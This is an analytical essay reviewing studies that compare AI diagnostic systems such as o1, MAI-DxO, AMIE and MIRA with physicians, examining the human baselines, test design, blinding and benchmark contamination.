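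The AI and the physician differed in some way on 199 visits. Physicians hired as judges rated both sides' recommendations for all of these visits and a sample of the rest, on a scale from optimal to potentially harmful. After weighting for the sampling, the AI was rated higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, so the AI was rated higher in about 65% of the visits where the ratings differed. Its lead was largest for urinary symptoms, where it was rated higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, each was rated higher in 14.4% of visits.

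The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the two sides' answers had different formats. K Health paid for the study, and its employees conducted the judging. The judging was also hard, since the first two judges' ratings were more than one level apart in 114 of the 199 disputed visits, which then needed a third judge. Nobody followed up the patients to see who recovered. Zeltzer and colleagues also left out 133 visits in which the AI gave no advice because its confidence was low, so the results apply only to cases where its confidence was fairly high.

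Even if the ratings are right, they are weaker evidence for departures than they seem. The judges' standard for an optimal recommendation included following clinical guidelines, and among their most common reasons for preferring the AI were that the physician had skipped a needed test or gone against a guideline, for instance by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. In those cases the AI followed expert consensus and the physician departed from it. The judges often preferred the physician when a patient said something different on video from what she had typed in the chat, or when the physician could see the problem on camera. These cases resemble Meehl's broken-leg example, because the physician knew a decisive fact that the AI did not.

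*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result. It compared an AI tool's findings with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans at Massachusetts General Hospital and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A thoracic radiologist who co-wrote the study reviewed these with both the AI's output and the original report in view, and sided with the report in all but two. The tool may be that poor, but the study's design may also have favored the reports. The radiologists had seen the tool's output before writing them, so they had already had a chance to adopt its better suggestions, and the reviewer may have found the reports easier to believe because he knew they came from colleagues. A blinded reviewer or a biopsy would help separate these explanations.

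Woznitza and colleagues can check their reviewers' judgments against later diagnoses. Experienced thoracic radiologists and specially trained radiographers at the hospitals reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI disagreed with the report. Woznitza and colleagues don't mention blinding. The reviewers found something to act on in 4,994, or 19%. (The abstract's figure of 6,750 includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Of the 21,511 X-rays on which they found nothing to act on, 57 were of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. Some of those tumors may have been invisible at the time, so the reviewers didn't necessarily make 57 mistakes, but without the follow-up nobody would know to look at those X-rays again.

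Some reviews can only favor one side. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* looked more closely at 11 patients, chosen partly because a CT scan was available, for whom the AI had flagged a rib fracture that the radiology report didn't mention. This kind of review can find fractures that radiologists missed but not ones that the AI missed, so it gives a value for *b* but none for *c*.

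*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on both kinds of disagreement, using data from 260,739 German screening examinations. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the AI found it highly suspicious, the software could show an alert. It showed 2,233 alerts, the radiologists accepted 1,077, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. Another 8,032 mammograms went to a consensus meeting even though the AI had tagged them as normal, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. In both kinds of disagreement, the "normal" reading was usually right, because very few women in a screening program have cancer. Only about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, but that can still justify a second look, since missing a cancer is much worse than rechecking a healthy woman.

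## Do language models diagnose better than physicians?

Most of the disagreements counted so far were over mammograms and X-rays, which specialized programs read. A language model that raises the possibility of arteritis in a 68-year-old woman works from the text of her chart. The fullest comparison of such models with physicians is by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. It includes six experiments, five on written cases and one on the records of real emergency patients. The experiments tested o1-preview on the written cases and its successor, o1, on the emergency records. OpenAI designed both models to work through a problem in steps before answering.

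### Written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes clinicopathological conferences, in which a physician reasons through a difficult real case before learning the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases since the 1950s, and Microsoft more recently used them to test its MAI-DxO system. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of the cases and asked for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis of the published paper, the list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Physicians judged the model's choice of the next test exactly right in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. The model did not do significantly worse on cases from after its training cutoff.

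The gap between 78% and 52% matters when deciding whether to let a system depart from expert consensus. One patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the right infection third, and the graders gave the list full marks. That is fair if the list is a suggestion to a physician, who can test for the right disease. But a system that acted on its first choice would have treated the patient for anthrax.

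The preprint compares these results only with those of earlier programs, including GPT-4. The second experiment compares o1-preview with physicians on 20 virtual patients from the journal's teaching program. Each case has four stages, which gave 80 write-ups, graded on a 10-point scale for how well the writer documented the reasoning. o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of the 80. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, did so on 28 of 80, and residents, who haven't, on 16 of 80. But because the scale grades documentation, a hurried physician who reasons well and writes little can score low. Brodeur and colleagues also measured how many of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss, such as arteritis, were listed at the first stage. o1-preview had a median of 92%, which was not significantly better than either group of physicians.

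The largest gap came in the third experiment, on management, which means deciding what to do for a patient. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes questions ranging from antibiotic use to end-of-life conversations. Across five cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, GPT-4 alone 42%, physicians with GPT-4 41%, and physicians with conventional resources, such as search engines, 34%. The physicians' answers came from an earlier study that had collected 375 of them, so physician performance is fairly well measured, but five cases are very few. Because a group of 25 experts developed the cases and their scoring, o1-preview's high score means that its answers matched those experts' judgments more often than ordinary physicians' answers did. This is good evidence that o1-preview can reproduce the expert consensus on these cases,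 but it doesn't show that the model can improve on that consensus.

Wei Xing, who works on AI at the University of Sheffield, noticed that physicians with GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4 alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he suggests that doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI. The fourth experiment is evidence against this. It used six unpublished diagnostic cases, to keep them out of training data. o1-preview scored 97%, GPT-4 92%, physicians with GPT-4 76% and physicians without it 74%. The physicians with GPT-4 would have scored higher if they had been copying its answers.

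Their scores came from a randomized trial of 50 physicians by Ethan Goh and colleagues (not the Goh who led the Singapore mammography study). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists possible reasons why the physicians gained so little, including that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. If that one is right, physicians may not change their minds even when a model's track record justifies departing from their judgment.

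In the fifth experiment, o1-preview and practitioners estimated probabilities before and after a test, and o1-preview usually came closer to the reference.

### The emergency room

For the last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose patients who came to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted. The published paper covers 76 patients and the preprint 79. The team copied the text of each patient's record at three stages. At triage, the record held little more than vital signs, the main complaint and a nurse's short note. By the second stage, it also included the emergency physician's examination and the first test results. The third stage came when the patient moved to a ward or to intensive care.

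At each stage, o1, GPT-4o and two attending internists read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians determined the final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and graded the lists without being told who had written them. A separate language model had put all the lists into the same format. This hid their source fairly well, since each grader answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. But one grader correctly identified the source for 14.8%. If that is a share of all the lists, this grader was right about nine times in ten when willing to guess.

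The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The triage and admission figures are from the published paper, as reported in Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*. The middle-stage figures are from the preprint.

| Stage | o1 | Better physician | Other physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 70% | 61% | 51% |
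| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

o1's lead over the better physician shrank from 12 percentage points to three as information came in. Three points is about two patients, and the difference at admission was not statistically significant. One likely reason for the narrowing is that the record by then included the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan. Anyone reading it could pick up a diagnosis that somebody else had already made.

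The experiment did not score the doctors who were treating these patients. Like o1, the two internists worked from the charts of people they had never met. So the results don't show how often o1 was right when it contradicted the treating doctors, which is what the hospital in the fever example would most like to know.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case where that happened. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI noticed the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, and correctly proposed that it was causing inflammation. The story has the same weakness as Wegener's, because nobody has published a list of the times o1 contradicted the treating team and was wrong. Xing similarly complains that the paper doesn't analyze which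 patients the model fails. Its mistakes could be concentrated among the elderly or people who don't speak English, and the average would not show it.

### What the authors claim

The preprint's title began with the word "Superhuman," which *Science* left out of the published title. The conclusion also changed, from a claim that language models had reached superhuman performance in general diagnostic and management reasoning to a claim, in the published abstract, that they have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning." The second claim is about tests and is much easier to defend. The preprint's numbers didn't fully support the stronger claim. On the six unpublished cases, for example, o1-preview's estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41.

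Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs help first, what to do right away and where to send the patient, and an accurate list of diagnoses is only part of that. The study also covers only internal and emergency medicine, and only text. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, doubts that o1 would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in the hospital. He told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) that the models are good at integrating information a physician has gathered but not at examining a patient or hearing the hesitation in someone's voice. In TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, Peter Brodeur says a model could get the top diagnosis right but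 also propose unnecessary tests that harm the patient.

The paper calls for prospective trials rather than for hospitals to start relying on the model, because nothing o1 wrote affected anyone's treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would have done better.

### Systems that order tests and plan treatment

In June 2026 *Nature* published two papers on systems that take on more of a doctor's job. One system, MIRA, is an agent, meaning it carries out a series of actions by itself. A team led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden built it to order tests, write prescriptions and recommend admission inside a sealed electronic health record. The team tested it on more than 500 past emergency cases from a public set of hospital records. A second AI agent played the patient and shared only what the real patient's record contained, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature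 studies*. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis 88.9% of the time across eight categories of disease. In the direct comparison with a panel of physicians, MIRA was right in nearly 88% of cases and the panel in 78%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026).

Xing, who also commented on this paper, points out that most of the lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. MIRA and the physicians both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap was smallest. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, so its lead could come from having more information or from combining it better, which Meehl wanted to keep separate. If the extra tests explain the lead, a hospital might get much of the benefit by having its physicians order more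 tests, but it might not if MIRA is better at reading the same results.

The other system is Google's AMIE. The preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India at managing the care of 100 fictional patients over several visits. Trained actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in three text chats spread over several days. One part of AMIE chats with the patient and answers within seconds. The other searches 627 clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one, with citations. The physicians could consult the same guidelines.

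Specialists who didn't know which plans were AMIE's judged 88% of its plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 74% of the physicians'. After the second and third visits, the difference was no longer significant. At the first visit, 94% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough, compared with 67% of the physicians', and the gap was still at least 20 points at the next two visits. Some of that gap may be because the physicians wrote less, since they had to fill in the forms by hand.

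AMIE's treatments also followed the guidelines more often, in 89% of first visits compared with 75%. The test was largely designed to measure this, because its scenarios and model treatment plans came from those same guidelines. AMIE therefore has a record of following expert consensus more closely than individual physicians do. That record could justify letting it contradict a doctor who has strayed from a guideline, but not letting it contradict the guideline itself. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre says that following guidelines so closely may or may not be an advantage in practice, where doctors often have to adapt to the individual patient. According to Xing, physicians in an earlier test with real patients wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did.

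### A weakness in listing alternatives

*Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026), a *JAMA Network Open* study that M3 Global Research cites alongside the one in *Science*, is less favorable. The models it tested were strong at naming the final diagnosis but weak at listing the alternatives, and they tended to settle on one disease too early. That could be disastrous for the feverish woman, because a model that settled on infection at the start would agree with her physicians and never mention arteritis.

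However, Rao and colleagues turned off web search and reasoning, so their finding doesn't show that models which reason before answering have the same weakness. Reasoning could make a large difference. On the management cases, o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, although it was also newer in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system would have little reason to turn reasoning off, but someone typing symptoms into a chatbot may well get a quick answer without it.

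The warning still deserves some weight for reasoning models, because o1-preview, which is one, was not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Repeating Rao and colleagues' test with reasoning turned on would show how much of the weakness remains.

### Which physicians, and which models

Other comparisons suggest that the outcome depends on how senior the physicians are. *Performance evaluation of large language models* used the cases of 154 emergency patients seen at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases and GPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for 15 junior physicians. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, three models had higher overall accuracy than an attending physician, who got 80%, but the chief physician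 did better than the models on the questions that required the most reasoning. The study had only one doctor at each level, so the difference between the two doctors may reflect the individuals as much as their ranks.

A model that gives a second opinion on a chart works only from text, and it is reasonable to ask whether a physician would do that job better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* therefore goes too far in dismissing all text-only comparisons as scientifically invalid because they put physicians on the AI's "home turf." The objection is much stronger against using these results to argue that a model should see the patient in the physician's place.

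The models in these studies are also old. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so the model was more than a year old when the paper came out. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* quotes Thomas Buckley, one of the paper's authors, comparing that to "ancient history." By late 2026, o1 is several generations behind.

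Newer general-purpose models have scored higher than AMIE, which Google built on Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training. For the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), the team reran the study with AI as both patient and judge, and included the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash without any medical training. Given only a basic prompt, the newer model produced appropriate plans at 95% of visits, compared with 72% for the full AMIE system. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have favored its own style, so the size of that gap is doubtful. The team also used a multiple-choice test on medications, which has fixed answers. On 300 questions drawn from American drug labels and answered without reference materials, the physicians got 48% right, AMIE 59%, GPT-5 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%.

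So the leads in these studies probably understate what current models could do on the same tasks. The studies agree that a good model is at least about as likely as a typical physician to name the right disease when both read the same text. They differ on when the model's advantage is largest. o1's lead was largest when there was the least information, and MIRA's was largest when the test results were clear, perhaps because MIRA could order the tests itself. The *Science* and *Nature* papers all call for more research before anyone uses their systems to treat patients. For the woman with the fever, the results are a good reason for her physicians to read the model's differential and explain to themselves why they reject arteritis. They are a much weaker reason to start steroids over the physicians' objections, since none of these studies followed what happened to patients when a model overruled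 their doctors.

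## Did the human experts get a fair test?

How far a model leads physicians depends on the human baseline, meaning who the physicians are, what they may use and how their answers are scored. A weak baseline can make an ordinary model look spectacular, so it deserves the closest look where the lead is largest. One of the largest leads belongs to MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard cases. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, who had to work without colleagues or a search engine.

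### How Microsoft's benchmark works

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. O1-preview worked on the same kind of case but received all the findings at once. Here the physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who is in the hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. At each turn, the physician or AI system can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

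A language model called the gatekeeper supplies the answers. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to reveal a finding only when the player asks for it, to refuse vague requests and never to interpret a result. If a player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed to players that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

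Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge about five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

The benchmark also estimates the cost of each diagnosis, because a player could otherwise do well by ordering every available test. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from an American health system's 2023 list.

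MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper tests and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on o3, started with a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The gatekeeper, answering as the patient, admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

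### Physicians with and without references

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the team had held back while developing the system, and typed their requests to the same gatekeeper. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best physician got 41%. MAI-DxO got 79.9% with a limited budget and 85.5% in its most accurate version. Its figures cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the 56, so using the full set doesn't inflate their advantage over the physicians.

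The team told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other outside resources, for two reasons. The cases are online, so searching for a few unusual findings might lead straight to the answer. Some search engines also now show AI-written summaries, so the test could have ended up comparing one AI with another.

These are good reasons to keep physicians off the open internet, but they don't justify denying them textbooks. A ban on references also affects physicians more, because they learn where to look things up, while a language model has already absorbed an enormous amount of medical text in training. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the study took away textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, which they consider core resources of modern practice. Microsoft could have provided an offline library, or used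 unpublished cases and let the physicians search freely. The trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians took the second approach.

*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026 that let some physicians look things up. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), which reports Microsoft's announcement. The new version also added 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. The more exact figures here come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), which mentions references only for the physicians who scored 36.1%.

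| Version and cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, published cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9–85.5% |
| 2026, published cases, no references | 22% | 83.2% |
| 2026, published cases, with references | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 2026, emergency records | 46.8% | 80.3% |

The ban on references did make physicians look worse. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could use references, compared with almost four times as accurate as those who couldn't. But references closed less than a quarter of the gap. If any physicians found the published case while searching, references helped even less with actual diagnosis.

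Part of the improvement may also have come from ordering more tests. The physicians in the preprint spent an average of $2,963 per case. Those who could use references in the new version spent $4,725, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). Perhaps reading about a disease gave them more reasons to test for it.

Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google had found a smaller benefit from searching in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They gave clinicians about 300 cases from the same journal, with all the findings up front, and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Clinicians listed the right one 36.1% of the time unaided, 44.4% with search and 51.7% with help from a version of Google's AMIE, which scored 59.1% by itself. (The 36.1% figure appears in both studies by coincidence.) Even with ten guesses and no need to gather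 the findings, unaided clinicians missed almost two-thirds of the diagnoses. These cases are therefore very hard for most doctors, and Microsoft's unusual format can't fully explain why its physicians did badly.

### Generalists working alone

Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases come from all over medicine, but they concede that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. The 20% therefore measures how often generalists can complete diagnoses that they would normally refer to specialists.

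Giving each case to the right specialist would not easily fix this, because the choice of specialist is a large hint. A hematologist who receives a case can guess that the problem is in the blood. A fairer test would let generalists decide when to refer and to whom, and charge them for the consultation as it does for a scan.

Carvalho and colleagues also think that 21 physicians are too few to support broad conclusions, but this objection is weaker. The 21 produced 764 diagnoses, and even if all of them had done as well as the best one, MAI-DxO would still have led by about 40 percentage points. Recruiting another hundred generalists would make the estimate of generalists' performance more precise without showing how well specialists such as rheumatologists would do.

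The physicians also worked alone, and a group should do better. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of thinking of the right disease, at least one of them would think of it in 67% of cases. A real group would do worse than that, partly because it would still have to recognize which member was right. Nobody has measured how much worse, since neither version of the study included teams.

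Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its underlying model, so Microsoft's comparison of a simulated panel of five with a single doctor is less unfair than it looks. In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6%. In the new version, DoNews reports, GPT-5 scored 78.9% alone and 83.2% as part of MAI-DxO. The panel mainly saved money, reducing the average cost per case from $8,409 to $5,430.

Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital-like teams. For somebody deciding whether to believe a model, the right comparison depends on who disagrees with it. If the feverish woman's only doctors are generalists who haven't consulted anyone, MAI-DxO's record suggests that their rejection of arteritis is weak evidence against it. If a rheumatologist and an infectious disease specialist have also examined her and rejected arteritis,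 the record is almost no help, because it contains no cases in which the system disagreed with people like them.

### Time and effort

The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study, and they averaged 36, or about seven hours of work. A doctor with a dangerously ill patient can think about the case overnight. She also has a stronger reason to persist than the physicians in the study, who could give up and guess without harming anyone.

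Nori and colleagues found that physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so greater persistence might have helped. But they didn't vary the time or the incentives, so the size of this effect is unknown. Spending alone can't explain the gap, because in the new version, according to DoNews, a budget-conscious setting of MAI-DxO scored 80.9% at $2,241 per case, less than half of what the physicians with references spent.

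### A patient made of text

Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the work it represents. The Microsoft benchmark has more of it than a test that provides every finding at once, since working out what to ask is much of a doctor's job. But there is no patient to examine, so a physician who requests the results of a physical examination gets a written finding. She can't press on the abdomen herself or notice that the patient looks frightened, which puts her at a disadvantage against a model that works in text anyway.

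The gatekeeper also makes the job easier for both sides because it replies in clinical language and has the complete file. Real patients forget symptoms, or don't mention them because they seem unrelated.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people supply the information to language models. Their 2025 paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, describes a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. The participants read short medical scenarios, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what kind of care to seek. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they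 would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

Some participants left out important details, and some didn't use a correct suggestion from the chatbot. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details a user hasn't mentioned. MAI-DxO may lose less accuracy than these chatbots did, because it asks its own questions. But it scored 83% in conversations with a gatekeeper, and the Oxford result is a good reason not to expect the same accuracy with a confused patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will talk to the system themselves.

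### Nobody in the test was healthy

Every patient in the 304 cases had something wrong, often something rare. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO gives a false positive, finding a disease in someone who doesn't have it. A diagnostician who suspects a rare illness behind every headache loses little on this benchmark, but could do a lot of harm in a clinic where most headaches go away by themselves. When few patients have a disease, most positive results can be false, as in the German mammography screening.

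Physicians' training teaches them to expect common diseases. This helps in a clinic but may have hurt them on cases that a journal chose for being difficult and instructive. The emergency records fit this explanation, since MAI-DxO's lead was about 34 percentage points on those more typical cases, compared with 47 on the published ones. The smaller lead could have other causes, such as easier diagnoses. The emergency records also don't solve the false alarm problem, because they leave out patients whom the hospital examined and sent home.

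### What a good baseline needs

Poor human baselines are common outside medicine too. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that most researchers neither construct them carefully enough nor describe them fully enough. It recommends that researchers define the population the baseline represents and recruit enough people from it. They should then give people and models the same questions, score them in the same way, and account for differences in effort, such as time and pay. They should also report how uncertain the human results are and publish enough detail for others to check the comparison. A baseline can also go out of date, as one has for superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records.

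The Microsoft preprint follows much of this advice. Physicians and AI systems had the same opening text, gatekeeper and judge, and the paper reports the physicians' experience, time and spending. It does worse at matching its claims to the population tested. One section is titled "Explaining superhuman performance," but the baseline can support only the claim that the system outperforms generalists working alone.

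Identical conditions aren't always fair, either. Researchers who want to know whether a model or a physician reasons better should give both the same facts and tools. But a hospital deciding whom to believe should compare them as each would normally work. The model should have whatever tools the hospital would give it, and the physicians should have their references, their colleagues and the patient in front of them. The *Science* version moved toward this by allowing references, but it still mostly compares how well each side reasons under the same conditions.

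### When no specialist is available

Nori and colleagues defend their comparison partly by pointing to remote and poorly equipped places, where the system might improve accuracy even if it couldn't match a team of specialists. This is a strong argument. If a patient's only doctor is a generalist with nobody to refer her to, a specialist in a distant city can't help her, even one who would do better than both the doctor and the system. The generalist is the right baseline for her, and requiring the system to beat a team of specialists first could deprive her of the correct diagnosis.

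But then the generalists in the study have to resemble the patient's own doctor. The preprint's physicians practiced in the United States or Britain and worked on cases from an American journal. A doctor in rural Malawi may know much more than they do about the diseases her patients get, and she may be unable to order half the tests that MAI-DxO relies on. A patient with no doctor has to use the system by herself, and for her the Oxford experiment is more relevant evidence.

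Some of the system's suggestions would still be valuable. DoNews describes a patient from the new version who had months of falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C. A remote clinic may be unable to run that test, but it can give the patient vitamin C, which is cheap and very unlikely to cause harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

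## Could the model have seen the answers beforehand?

Microsoft barred its physicians from using search engines because the cases were online. But a language model may have been trained on the same cases, and instructions can't undo that training. "Contamination" means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. "Answer leakage" means that the answer reaches the model some other way during a test, such as through a search result or a hint in the case text.

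Contamination usually helps only the model, since few physicians will remember one case report from 2019, but leakage can help both sides. In the emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, which both o1 and the two internists could read. Leakage distorts the comparison more when only the model has a search tool.

To see how much memory can matter, suppose a model and the hospital's physicians are equally good. Each correctly diagnoses 264 of the 400 fever patients, including 40 whom the other gets wrong, and both are wrong about 96. Now suppose the model has read the correct diagnoses of a random quarter of the patients. It also gets right 10 of the 40 patients whom only the physicians had diagnosed correctly, and 24 of the 96 whom both had missed. That leaves 64 patients whom only the model diagnoses correctly and 30 whom only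 the physicians do. The model's accuracy has risen to 74.5% while the physicians' is still 66%, which would seem to justify letting the model overrule them.

### Looking for memorized questions

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three ways of detecting it in six models, using MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

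Reddy and Karmakar first looked for text overlap by searching the web for nine questions from each subject. They flagged a question if the results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the 513 questions. This method can miss rewritten copies and text that the search engine doesn't cover, and finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it. The results for single subjects are very rough, since the 66.7% for philosophy means six questions out of nine. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added three to five percentage points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

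In the second method, they hid either a wrong option or a long word in the question and asked the model to supply it. They counted a question as memorized if the model supplied the exact word or at least half of the option's wording, which flagged 72.5% of questions on average. That is surely too high, because language models learn by predicting text and can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never seen. A wrong option is also easy to guess if the other options form a series. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence of memory. The method can also miss contamination, because a model may remember the right answer but none of the wrong ones.

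The third method was to reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording referred to the key people or things only indirectly. But working out an indirect reference is an extra step, so some of the drop may be unrelated to memory. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and it did nine points better on its own plain paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorization. A fault in how they read its answers seems more likely, since DeepSeek-R1 never supplied a hidden word exactly and the other models did so at least half the time.

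The three methods don't agree on which subjects are most contaminated, although the audit claims they do. The first two rank science and mathematics highest, but the third, rewording, lowered scores most in law and ethics. The audit makes it likely that the models had seen some of MMLU, but it doesn't establish how much that raised their scores.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, studied SARA, a public set of tax-law cases. They showed models an original case among slightly altered versions and asked which was the original. They first measured which list positions each model favored, then put the original in other positions. After a correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. Gemini 3 Pro was also better at judging whether a statement followed from the law and the facts, scoring 95% compared with GPT-4o's 83%.

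The models with high quiz scores tended to be newer, so they might have been better at tax law anyway, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish causality. They therefore changed the test. These are the results on yes-or-no cases that require arithmetic:

| Model | Original cases | New numbers in the cases | New numbers in the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
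| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

The altered cases may be harder, which would produce the same pattern as memorization. Where the case numbers changed, the new false statements misstated the tax by only 1% to 5%, so a model has to calculate almost exactly. A model may also default to the usual tax rule even if it has never seen SARA. GPT-4o's score held steady, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the explanation, since harder cases should have lowered its score too. The paper concludes that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models, which is plausible but more than these results show.

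### Unpublished and recent cases

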